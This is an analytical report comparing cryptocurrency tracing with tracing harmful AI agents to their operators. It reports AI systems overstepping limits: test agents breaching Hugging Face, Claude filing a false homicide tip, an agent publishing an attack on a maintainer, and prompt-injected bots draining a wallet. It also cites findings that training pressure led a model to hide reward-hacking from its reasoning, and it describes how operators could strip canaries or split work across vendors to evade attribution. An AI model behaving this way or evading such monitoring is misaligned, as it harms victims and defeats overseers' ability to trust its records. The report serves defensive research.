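Chainalysis estimates that illicit cryptocurrency flows reached a record $154 billion in 2025, Bloomberg Government reports. The company sells tracing software and investigative help to governments and businesses. A large estimate helps persuade police forces that they need its tools, but Chainalysis also sells to exchanges, which don't want people to think cryptocurrency is mostly for criminals. We therefore can't tell from its business interests whether the estimate is too high or too low.

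Much of the $154 billion was not stolen, so the total is a poor benchmark for how much stolen money has been recovered. One reason for the record was an almost 700% increase in the value sent to "sanctioned entities", such as organisations that a government has banned its citizens from paying. A payment for oil can break sanctions without leaving a victim to repay.

The Prince Group bitcoin, the largest seizure on record, was worth $15 billion in October 2025. The coins had left Chen's wallets by the end of 2020, and their price had risen about fourfold since, so the seizure shouldn't be counted as a tenth of the year's $154 billion in illicit money. The scam industry's income may be a better comparison. The Justice Department's complaint cites estimates that scams in Cambodia bring in between $12.5 billion and $19 billion a year, which makes the seizure about equal to one year of that income.

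Chainalysis and Elliptic both estimate that North Korea stole about $2 billion in 2025. Their agreement is only limited reassurance, because the well-known Bybit theft makes up roughly three quarters of the total. The companies could still disagree about many smaller thefts without changing the total much.

### The cases nobody announces

Governments issue press releases when they seize money, but rarely when an investigation fails. Ten announced successes might come from 12 investigations or from 12,000, and nobody outside the agencies can calculate a success rate without knowing how many failed. The four cases above can't be used to estimate one, because they are well known for their size or their results.

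The missing cases probably include many small ones. Fortune (2025) reports that Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025. ICIJ and its partners interviewed dozens of scam victims, many of whom had gone to the police and heard nothing back. An analyst might have been able to trace their money in an afternoon, but that possibility did not help them. Their experience reflects limited police resources more than the limits of clustering.

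Secrecy can also hide successes. The United States had control of the Prince Group bitcoin before it told anyone, and other agencies may be holding coins in cases they have not announced.

To measure recovery fairly, researchers could take every theft reported in one year and check each after, say, five years. They would need to count both the money recovered and the victims repaid. According to Fortune, three thefts accounted for more than two thirds of the money stolen in 2025. If police recovered all the money from those three thefts and nothing else, they would have recovered most of the total, but almost every victim would remain unpaid.

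### Does tracing deter crime?

The theft figures show little sign that North Korea has been deterred. Chainalysis estimates that its hackers stole about 50% more in 2025 than in 2024. Elliptic recorded twice as many thefts in January 2026 as in January 2025, although a single month can be unusual. American investigators have publicly blamed North Korea for these thefts, but its government won't hand over the hackers, who work for it, and they have kept about 95% of the money stolen from Bybit out of the company's reach.

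A thief in New York has more to fear from tracing than North Korea does, so these figures don't show that tracing fails to deter people whom police can arrest. They also don't show how much North Korea would have stolen without tracing. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare similar criminals who faced different risks of being caught, such as thieves in one country before and after its police began tracing small thefts.

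Enforcement may also push criminals into other channels instead of stopping them. German authorities closed the exchange eXch and, with Swiss authorities, disrupted the mixer Cryptomixer. Bybit says both had moved criminal money. If the launderers switched to similar services, these actions delayed them and perhaps raised their fees. People hiding payments have changed tools before, as when AlphaBay's customers took up Monero, but we can't tell from that how many criminals gave up.

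The clearest sign of displacement in the 2026 estimates is a move towards cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Government attributes much of the growth in illicit flows to countries trying to evade sanctions that restrict their access to ordinary banks. Some of their payments have therefore moved from private bank records to public ledgers, where analysts can follow them even if no company will block them.

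## How does the record of AI activity differ from a public ledger?

When a sanctioned payment moves from a private bank to a public ledger, it becomes part of a record that analysts can search in full. No single record covers an AI agent's activity. The vendor, the operator, the makers of the agent's tools and the people it affects may each have records of part of it, and some actions may leave no trace with any of them.

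| Property | Public ledger | Record of AI activity | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A coin moves only if the ledger records it | An agent can act without anyone logging it | A trail without gaps |
| Conservation | An owner can spend each coin once | Anyone can copy an agent, a prompt or a credential | Following one item from holder to holder |
| Authority | A valid signature moves the coin | A user, a planted instruction or the agent's own error may cause the action | Explaining an action by who controls the account |
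| Time order | Every copy has the same sequence | Each company has its own clock and log | Reliable matching of events by time |
| Permanence | Entries stay | Companies delete old logs | Using new methods on old cases |
| Public access | Anyone can read it | Only the company that holds the log can read it, unless it shares | Searches across all users, and outside checks |
| Exit | A thief usually needs an exchange to get ordinary money | Much of the harm needs no exit | A business that can name the culprit |

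### Gaps and copies

Bitcoin's ledger is complete because recording a payment is what moves the coin. If the extortionist's transfer to D had never reached the ledger, D would have nothing to spend. People can still trade in an exchange's private books, but those trades don't move coins on the ledger. An analyst who finds no payment from A to X therefore knows that A never paid X directly. An agent's log, however, is only a by-product of its work. An email arrives whether or not the operator's software kept a copy, so a missing log entry is weak evidence that the agent never sent it.

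Coins also can't be copied. Analysts could follow a peeling chain because the rest of the money had to be in one of the outputs, and they could eliminate Monero decoys because nobody can spend a coin twice. Text can be copied, so an operator can start a thousand agents from one prompt, and a stolen vendor credential works for the thief and the owner at the same time. Chocron and colleagues add that a single task may start several agents and sessions. An investigator who finds the same prompt in two accounts can't eliminate either one, because both may have acted. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) says a system for agents must provide unique identities that nobody can duplicate, a property that coins already have.

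### One account, several possible causes

Software that uses a web service usually has a key that has limited permissions and that the service can revoke. Alqithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that nobody can revoke a ledger's secret key in this way. Clustering relies on the control that the secret key gives.

Knowing who controls an agent explains much less about what it did. Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer's file. A user may have asked for the deletion, a document may have contained a planted instruction, or the agent may have picked the wrong file. An investigator who attributes the deletion to the company's account is right in all three cases, but still doesn't know whether to discipline an employee, look for an attacker or repair the software.

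### Clocks, deletion and access

The time on a Bitcoin block can be wrong by an hour or more, but every copy of the ledger puts the blocks in the same order. Separate companies' logs have no shared order. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Neither vendor's log could have contained the whole operation. If a mail provider's clock runs three seconds behind an AI vendor's, an email can appear to have been sent before the model drafted it. Investigators can still match events by time when little else is happening, but this is harder with a busy vendor, which handles a great many calls in three seconds.

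AlphaBay's customers lost their privacy because the public ledger still held records of their payments when researchers developed a way to trace them. AI vendors keep logs for a limited time, so a method invented in 2028 will be useless for a session deleted in 2026. Prompts can contain medical questions and business plans, so deleting logs protects people, and vendors can't open their logs to everyone.

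Researchers could measure clustering errors because they could download the whole ledger. Outsiders can't download an AI vendor's session records. In the Bitcoin Fog case, the defence could reproduce much of the government's clustering, but someone whom a vendor wrongly identifies may have no data to check.

### Does the wrongdoer need an exit?

Bitcoin thieves usually need an exchange to spend what they stole, so investigators can wait for them there. This approach works only for crimes that produce money. When an agent harasses someone or wipes a database, the damage is immediate and its operator has nothing to cash out.

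Agents often have to go through a business earlier than cryptocurrency thieves do, however, because an agent built on a hosted model needs the vendor at every step. Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated criminals often depend on hosted models because the models are convenient and capable. The vendor is then better placed to observe the activity than an exchange, which may see only the last step of a theft. Investigators lose this checkpoint when an agent runs on an open-weight model, and are left with older kinds of clues, such as IP addresses.

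### Where AI records are richer

A Bitcoin transaction records amounts and addresses but not the reason for the payment. An agent's log can include the user's request, every page the agent read, every tool it called and what each tool returned. With a complete log, an auditor can often tell whether the agent acted on a user's request or a planted instruction by looking at the text it received before acting.

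Some parts of a log are better evidence than others. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) separates information that comes from the agent, such as its reflections and tool inputs, from information that comes from its environment, such as tool results. An auditor can compare the two. If an agent wrote that it had backed up a file but the backup tool returned an error, the auditor should trust the tool's result more. The comparison assumes that nobody has altered the log, and tamper-evident logs help auditors check this.

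### Can an auditor rely on written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This apparent record of motives may leave out what changed the model's answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Young added hints that pointed to a particular answer, for instance in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model had acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

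The share of cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged what had influenced its answer ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. An auditor who relied on the worst model's reasoning would have missed the real influence in about three cases out of five. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three methods of judging acknowledgement, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

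Which text the auditor gets also matters. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an auditor who has only the final answers would miss most of the hints.

A hint resembles a planted instruction because both are outside text that changes what the model does, so these results bear directly on whose instruction an agent followed. But a model can often answer a multiple-choice question without much written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent planning a twenty-step intrusion probably has to write down some of the plan, so its notes may be good evidence of how it carried out the intrusion and weaker evidence of why it began.

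Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning itself. Signs that the model was exploiting flaws in its grading rose by 26%, while words related to such cheating fell by 61%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought that cheating was declining.

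*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that people increasingly use written reasoning as an audit log, and calls such audits unsound if the reasoning doesn't reflect the model's computation. *Follow the Norm* (2026) defends the use of written reasoning, arguing that we hold officials to the explanations they give, not to their private thoughts, and that a model's explanation reveals its priorities even if the model produced it afterwards. That is a reasonable way to judge whether an agent gives acceptable justifications, but it doesn't show an auditor whether a planted instruction caused a payment. For that purpose, written reasoning is best used as a lead to check against the text the agent received and the tools it called.

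### An agent that pays from its own wallet

Some agents have a cryptocurrency wallet, so a public ledger records part of what they do. The wallet lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that this doesn't make the agent independent, because the operator can still shut down the computers it runs on. There is therefore still an operator for an investigator to look for.

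Suppose Alice puts 20 USDC in a wallet for her agent and asks it to compare three suppliers. The agent finds a website that sells company reports for 0.05 USDC each. The site uses x402, a protocol named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". When the agent requests a report, the site replies with that code, a price and an address. The agent's software signs an authorisation for 0.05 USDC and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator sends the authorisation to the ledger and pays the transaction fee, and the site delivers the report.

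| Question | What the ledger shows | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| How much, and when? | 0.05 USDC, and the time of the block | |
| Who paid whom? | The wallet's address and the seller's address | An exchange or the seller, for names |
| What did the payer buy, and did it arrive? | Nothing | The seller's web server |
| Was the payer an AI agent, and which model did it use? | Nothing | The operator's software and the vendor's log |
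| Whose instruction was it? | Nothing | The prompts and web pages in the agent's log |
| Had the operator allowed it? | Nothing, unless the wallet's program enforces limits | The operator's instructions and policies |

On Base, an Ethereum-family ledger where much of this activity takes place, the USDC program marks the payment with an event called AuthorizationUsed. Like any signature on a ledger, the event shows that someone used the key, but despite its name, it doesn't show that Alice wanted the payment.

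The ledger entry would be the same if a planted instruction on a web page had told the agent to buy the report, or if Alice had used a script with no language model. There may also be no specific instruction to find, since Alice asked for a comparison and may never have thought about buying reports. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish agents that carry out explicit commands, such as swapping one currency for another, from those that plan their own steps towards a goal.

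Ordinary tracing still works on part of this trail. If Alice funded the wallet from an exchange, an investigator can trace the 20 USDC back to the exchange and ask for her name. That identifies the operator without help from the model's vendor, but it doesn't answer the last three questions in the table.

In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of one token to a stranger on social media. According to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a request for a small donation. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, blames a software bug and reports that the agent sent 1,000 times the tokens it intended. The sources also value the tokens differently, at $441,000 and about $250,000. Anyone can look up on the public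 ledger how many tokens moved, but the ledger doesn't show which account of the cause is right.

In May, someone used a planted instruction to make two AI systems, Grok and Bankrbot, send 3 billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Most of the money has since been returned. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* gives the block number and the recipient's address, and reports that the attacker's social media account disappeared within minutes. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that nobody had stolen a private key, and that its reporters could not review the original instruction because it had been deleted. The ledger still records the payment, but the best evidence of why it happened was on a website, where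 it could be deleted.

Better wallets could record more about permission. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent shouldn't have a key that gives it complete control, and proposes spending caps, lists of approved payees, human approval for large sums and audit labels. A program on the ledger can enforce a cap, but deciding whether a purchase suits the user's purpose will often have to happen elsewhere. AP2, a framework Google developed, uses signed "mandates" that define what an agent may do, as CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* explains. A mandate allowing Alice's agent to spend up to 10 USDC on reports would prove that the payment was within its limits, but the agent could still have chosen the report because of a planted instruction.

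### How much do agents actually pay?

Headline figures for agent payments usually count everything that passes through a payment system. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, repeats Keyrock's estimate that AI agents settled over $73 million in 176 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026. But the payment system x402 works just as well for scripts as for agents, and both leave the same record. Hodge (2026) tried to separate agent payments from script payments in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study by the tracing company TRM Labs.

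| What Hodge counted, from May 2025 | Value |
|---|---|
| All payments through known x402 facilitators on three ledgers | $52.7 million |
| The same, without self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.6 million |
| Of these, payments that pass a loose test for an agent | about $1.9 million (7.5%) |
| Of these, payments that pass a strict test | about $150,000 (0.6%) |

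The loose test requires small payments of varying size. The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have used more than one seller or joined a public registry of agents. Hodge admits that an agent that repeatedly buys the same thing would fail both tests and be counted as a script. A script that buys many different things could also pass as an agent, so neither figure is a firm limit.

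In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. Facilitators had sent all of these payments to the ledger from 129 addresses, so an analyst who treated the sender as the payer would have been wrong every time. The researchers used the signatures to identify 491,587 paying addresses.

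The researchers then found that most of the usual signs of fake trading are useless here. Investigators look for regular timing, identical small amounts and many wallets funded from one source. Honest agents can show all these signs, because they run automatically, pay fixed prices and often belong to a platform that fills its customers' wallets from one account. Clustering by shared funding could group those unrelated customers, much as the Mt. Gox cluster once did.

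The researchers could still test whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group. In 21.2% of payments it provably did not, mostly because wallets were paying themselves. Another 63.8% stayed within a linked cluster. In the largest cluster, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the 337. Facilitators paid the fees, so the operator could raise its transaction count almost for free, and a higher count meant a higher place in public rankings. The researchers don't accuse anyone of fraud, since a cluster could be a platform's internal accounting.

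Although the researchers could see every payment, they could only say that genuine independent trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million, a more than hundredfold range. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached an advertised service from outside its cluster.

Broader counts are even less informative. Bitquery, an analytics company, counted 18.3 million payments of this general kind in August 2026, worth $2.59 billion, but its data doesn't distinguish between shop purchases, exchange deposits and transfers between ledgers. Arbitrum, another ledger in the Ethereum family, had 1.9% of the payments but 90% of the money, or about $6,700 per payment, which is implausible for agents buying web pages. Even *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, an investor with an interest in the industry's growth, cuts one 30-day total from a reported $24 million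 to $3 million on the ledger, and then to $1.6 million after excluding wash trades, in which people trade with themselves.

Labels can also be misleading. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) has an "AI agent" category of 10,007 Ethereum addresses. Its largest contributors included programs that route trades and bots that profit from the order of transactions, neither of which needs a language model. To test how well any of these methods recognises agents, researchers need payments of known origin. They could create some by running their own agents and scripts, much as Meiklejohn and colleagues made purchases to learn which addresses belonged to which services.

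## How have harmful AI agents been traced to their operators, and could it be done faster?

A payment rarely shows whether an AI agent made it. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, staff could tell an agent was responsible, but nobody knew it was OpenAI's until the two companies compared private records.

### How two companies matched their records

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the attack, reconstructed the timeline in hours, and listed the credentials that the attacker had touched. They still didn't know which model had powered the agent, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight, so they couldn't tell which vendor to ask.

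In a later technical report, OpenAI described the same days from its side.

| July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | An agent compromises part of the production systems | Staff don't know that agents in an internal security test have reached Hugging Face |
| 16 | The company discloses the intrusion, with the model unknown | |
| 17 | | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
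| 19 | | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the internal tests, and staff see no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 | Staff confirm that OpenAI's evidence matches their own | Responders find Hugging Face credentials that their agents had collected |
| 21 | | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore asked about the intrusion three days before it realised that its own agents had caused it.

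On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined an account at an outside storage service, where the company's agents had been keeping files. They found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It had also found the same storage account in its own investigation, along with the hostname of an OpenAI server.

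Together, the three matches leave little doubt, though some are stronger than others. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them too. A login for the storage account had also been public. From the credentials, OpenAI concluded only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname is stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use a server inside OpenAI.

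The reasoning resembles address clustering, but a Bitcoin analyst can find the link on the public ledger, while here each company held only one of the two sets of records that had to be compared. The companies made the link within a day of exchanging details. Most of the delay came earlier, when neither company knew that the other's records mattered.

OpenAI might have noticed sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. Nobody outside the company could have seen these early signals, and OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

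This case was easy partly because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so it had no customer's identity to protect and didn't need a court order to share what it knew. It also wanted to help, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive praising its collaboration. A criminal who had rented a model from OpenAI would not have contacted the victim.

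Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods are good enough for a single incident, but they worry about the number of incidents, because each one needs its own investigation across several organisations, with separate records, permissions and delays. The Hugging Face case fits that description. Both companies brought in outside specialists, and OpenAI describes its response as involving the whole company. A small business that received a few thousand unwanted requests from an agent could not expect the same effort.

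### When the vendor notices first

Some attributions begin with the vendor, before the affected party knows about the incident. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that Claude filled in the form as if it might have information about a case.

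Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained of hearing nothing for months. When the police checked the site's records, they found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that it had never reached them.

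The police had the text of the tip all along, so they could have asked a vendor to search for it. But they had no reason to ask anyone about one spam message. If investigations start only when a victim complains, incidents that nobody notices will go unattributed.

Vendors can look for such incidents in their own logs but may not know which ones to search. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems. The scan had left out another set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

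Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A deliberately broad first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, a little under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as serious. The four incidents came from only seven test runs, so the first pass flagged more than a million transcripts for each of those runs. Such a broad search was possible because Claude could review millions of transcripts, but a vendor with less computing power might have to search more narrowly and miss more.

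A vendor can also catch a malicious customer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, alerted the authorities, and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate.

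Anthropic says that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic could tell from its own logs which accounts had attacked whom, but linking the group to a government takes other evidence. The published report doesn't include that evidence, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic on this point. Knowing which accounts were responsible could still help the affected organisations, because banning an account stops some of the activity even if nobody knows who was paying for the account.

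Anthropic gives groups like this one code names, in this case GTG-1002, and still did so in a later report covering cases from December 2025 to August 2026 (Anthropic (2026)). A code name works like a cluster with no attribution tag. Anthropic notes that it can see only the use of Claude, so this cluster may not cover the whole campaign.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. The AI agent behind the account then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh noticed the agent immediately but could not find out who ran it. Willison (2026) noted that the account's profile contained a row of crustacean emoji, a hint that the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents. Anyone can download OpenClaw, so this did not identify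 the operator.

Shambaugh plotted the account's activity using a method a reader had sent him. He reports in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. People need sleep, so this is good evidence that software was doing the work. It doesn't show who started the software or whether that person asked for the attack.

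He asked the operator to come forward and offer a unique key as proof. The operator would send him the key privately, then post it from one of the agent's accounts. Like a signature on a ledger, this would prove control of the account without revealing a name.

The operator came forward anonymously after leaving the agent running for six days. In a follow-up post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reports that, according to the operator, the agent had its own accounts on a separate virtual machine and used models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything it did. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instruction, 20% that the operator had directed the attack, and 5% that there was no agent at all. He based these estimates partly on the operator's story, which nobody could check.

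Shambaugh called the agent untraceable and could not trace it to its operator himself. He did find clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. Police with a subpoena might have learned more, because GitHub hosted the agent's account and could have had an email or IP address for whoever opened it.

### Planting text for the vendor to find

OpenAI and Hugging Face found their link by chance, when an alarm at one company led to files that mattered to the other. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a link on purpose. An investigator gives the agent something distinctive to read, called a canary, and the vendor searches its logs for the canary.

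Suppose that an agent is running a romance scam and one of its targets goes to the police. The investigation would have four steps:

1. **Inject.** A detective takes over the target's side of the conversation and mentions an invented reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent's software passes the message to the model, so the code enters the vendor's log.
2. **Request.** The detective notes when the agent received the message and asks each participating vendor to search a short period around that time. The period has to allow for queues and for clocks that disagree.
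3. **Search.** Each vendor checks the sessions that were active in that period. It does this on its own systems, so the police don't see anybody else's conversations.
4. **Return.** The vendor produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn, slow down or suspend an account itself, or give the police a name if they have the legal authority to demand it.

Investigators can easily get a canary to an agent that replies to messages. Other agents only initiate contact, so investigators have to guess where they will go next and plant canaries there. For example, an agent that crawls through a company's servers in order is fairly predictable. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary, which may waste the effort but doesn't add an innocent person to the list of suspects.

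A lexical canary is an exact code that works only if it reaches the vendor unchanged. A voice agent may mishear the code, an agent with a long history may replace old messages with a summary, and operators who want to avoid attribution may alter incoming text. The researchers designed semantic canaries for these cases. A semantic canary consists of a property such as the caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. The property can survive changes in wording, and the vendor detects it with a trained classifier.

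Many people are angry on the phone, so one such property isn't enough to identify someone. The detective picks several at random from a long list and works them all into the conversation. The vendor reports a session if it contains enough of them. In the tests with chat agents, the list had 30 writing patterns. There are about 14.3 million ways to choose nine of them, and an operator who knows the list may still not know which ones were chosen.

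If the vendor requires six of the nine patterns, the operator has to remove at least four of them to escape. An operator who doesn't know which nine were chosen would have to remove 25 of the 30 to be certain. The researchers choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so removing many of them should make the agent worse at it.

### How often the vendor finds the right session

The researchers tested the protocol in three settings. For chat agents, they generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations. For agents that collect information from websites, they marked 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and left about 200,000 unmarked. For hacking agents, they used attempts at 15 practice challenges and measured false matches on 150 unmarked attempts.

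When the operator didn't interfere, searches recovered every exact code the researchers had planted in a conversation or in a practice server's responses. Codes in web pages were less reliable, because some software discards part of the page before the model reads it. When a language model extracted the text, the visible codes with reported results still got through more than 60% of the time.

For semantic canaries, the results depended on how much the operator knew. The table gives the rates with five canaries per session.

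| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | Found, no resistance | Found, operator doesn't know the list | Found, operator knows the list | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking attempts | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Resistance made little difference on web pages, which tend to repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text. Chat messages are short and may express a property only once. In conversations, an operator who knew the list reduced detection from 96.4% to 19.2%. At this setting, the method would be nearly useless against a well-informed scammer.

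More canaries helped. With nine in each conversation, and a different threshold, the same kind of resistance reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%. It also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, and a scammer who loses track of names and sums of money will be less convincing. In separate runs with six canaries, resistance cut the hacking agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. These side effects were measured under different settings from the table's, so they can't be matched to the drops in detection there.

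An operator who knew every detail except the secret choice could discard any input that might match. In the strictest settings, this would mean discarding 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of ordinary web pages or 42.7% of unmarked hacking sessions. A spammer who can contact another million people for almost nothing might accept that loss, but someone harassing a particular person can't switch to a different victim.

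The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers didn't compare samples of the same length, so some of the detection may come from having more text to examine. The conversations were synthetic and came from one small model. Real customers write in more varied ways, so the false-positive rate in a vendor's traffic could be higher or lower.

### Two hundred wrong answers for one right one

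In the strictest chat setting, which required six of nine canaries, the vendor found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of unmarked ones. If 100,000 sessions are active during the search period and one belongs to the scammer, the vendor can expect about 200 innocent sessions to match (99,999 × 0.002). The scammer's session has a 79% chance of matching. On average, only about one match in 250 is the right one, and about one search in five misses the scammer.

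Narrowing the period the detective searches would help as much as a better detector. If only 1,000 sessions were active in that period, the vendor would expect two false matches. But a busy vendor may have millions of sessions running at once, and a million would produce 2,000 false matches. The vendor's ranking should also help, since the scammer's session will often contain more of the canaries than a chance match does. The published rates don't show how high the scammer's session would rank.

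The detective could also continue the conversation and plant a new random set of canaries. If the tests are independent and the same 100,000 sessions stay active, the vendor can multiply the rates:

| Tests a session must pass | Expected false matches | Chance that the scammer's session passes | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 79% | 0.4% |
| Two | 0.4 | 62% | 61% |
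| Three | 0.0008 | 49% | 99.8% |

Each extra test removes almost all of the remaining false matches, but it also adds another chance of missing the scammer. If the vendor ran three tests and accepted any session that passed at least two, rather than all three, the scammer's session would pass 89% of the time, with 1.2 false matches expected.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that errors in the two tests are independent. The canaries are ordinary writing habits, so a customer whose messages happen to contain many of the 30 patterns will probably keep using them, and may match whichever set the detective picks. If one in ten of the 200 falsely matched sessions matched again, 20 would remain after the second test instead of 0.4, and only about 3% of the matches would be right. Misses can repeat too, because software that removed the canaries from one message will probably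 remove them from the next. Bitcoin's change heuristics have the same weakness, because their errors concentrate in particular wallets.

A better second test would compare the scammer's replies with the model's output in each of the 200 sessions. The vendor can do this because its log contains what the model wrote as well as what it read. An unusual writing style would not by itself make an innocent customer's session match. An operator could reword the replies before sending them, but would then have to disguise both sides of the conversation.

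An unrelated session is extremely unlikely to contain the same long random code, but a matching session can still belong to someone innocent. If the target pastes the conversation into a chatbot to ask whether it looks like a scam, the target's own session will contain the code. Something similar could have happened at Hugging Face, whose staff first tried to analyse the attack by submitting large amounts of the attacker's commands to hosted models. A vendor that searched for those commands might have found the victim's sessions. A search limited to the time of the attack should exclude most such sessions, since the analysis came later.

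Chocron and colleagues want vendors to put every match through their abuse team or a legal process before acting on it, and to set the threshold according to how much harm a mistake would do. A vendor's own staff could reasonably review 200 sessions. But giving the police all 200 names would repeat the mistake of a subpoena based on a bad cluster, putting at least 199 innocent people under suspicion.

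The protocol could also expose people who have done no harm. Someone could try to identify an anonymous critic by sending them a coded message, hoping that an AI assistant read it, and asking the vendor whose account it was. The researchers would therefore accept requests only from authorised bodies, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, and would log every request for audit. That protects the critic from private individuals, but a government that harasses its critics may well be an authorised body in its own country.

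### Would canaries have helped in these cases?

Planting a canary is similar to making a test purchase from a Bitcoin service, because in both cases the investigator joins an interaction to leave a recognisable entry in a record. A researcher can find the purchase on the public ledger without anyone's help, and the resulting label can cover a whole cluster of addresses for years. Only the vendor can find a canary, and the match covers a single account, which the operator can abandon. But a canary can lead to an individual customer, while a test purchase usually identified a business.

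Hugging Face might not have needed to plant anything. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long passage that the agent has read as a lexical canary, as long as no other session in the search period contains it. Staff could have picked a harmless passage from a file the agent had opened and sent it to the main vendors, along with the time from their own log. OpenAI might then have found the match within hours, without waiting for its own alarm on 19 July, if it had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions. A company can easily overlook some of its own transcripts, as Anthropic did in its first scan.

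The matplotlib agent would have been a good target because it checked GitHub for comments and answered them. GitHub's abuse team could have posted a comment containing a code and asked each vendor to search its logs for the code. The operator switched between vendors, which made it hard for any of them to notice a pattern of behaviour. Switching would have offered little protection against this search, because whichever vendor handled the comment would have the code in its log. But the comment would have been public, so other people's agents might have read it and matched too.

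Canaries could not have sped up the discovery of the Philadelphia tip, because the police didn't know there was anything to trace. Even if they had recognised the tip as an agent's work, they would have had little chance to plant a code, because Claude had submitted one form and moved on. They could only have asked vendors to search their logs for the words of the tip, which would have worked only while the vendor still had the log.

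A match also leads only to an account, which may belong to a company that resells access to the model, such as a platform for automated phone calls. Investigators would then have to ask that company which customer was responsible. The account holder may even be a victim of theft, like the owner of a stolen Bitcoin key.

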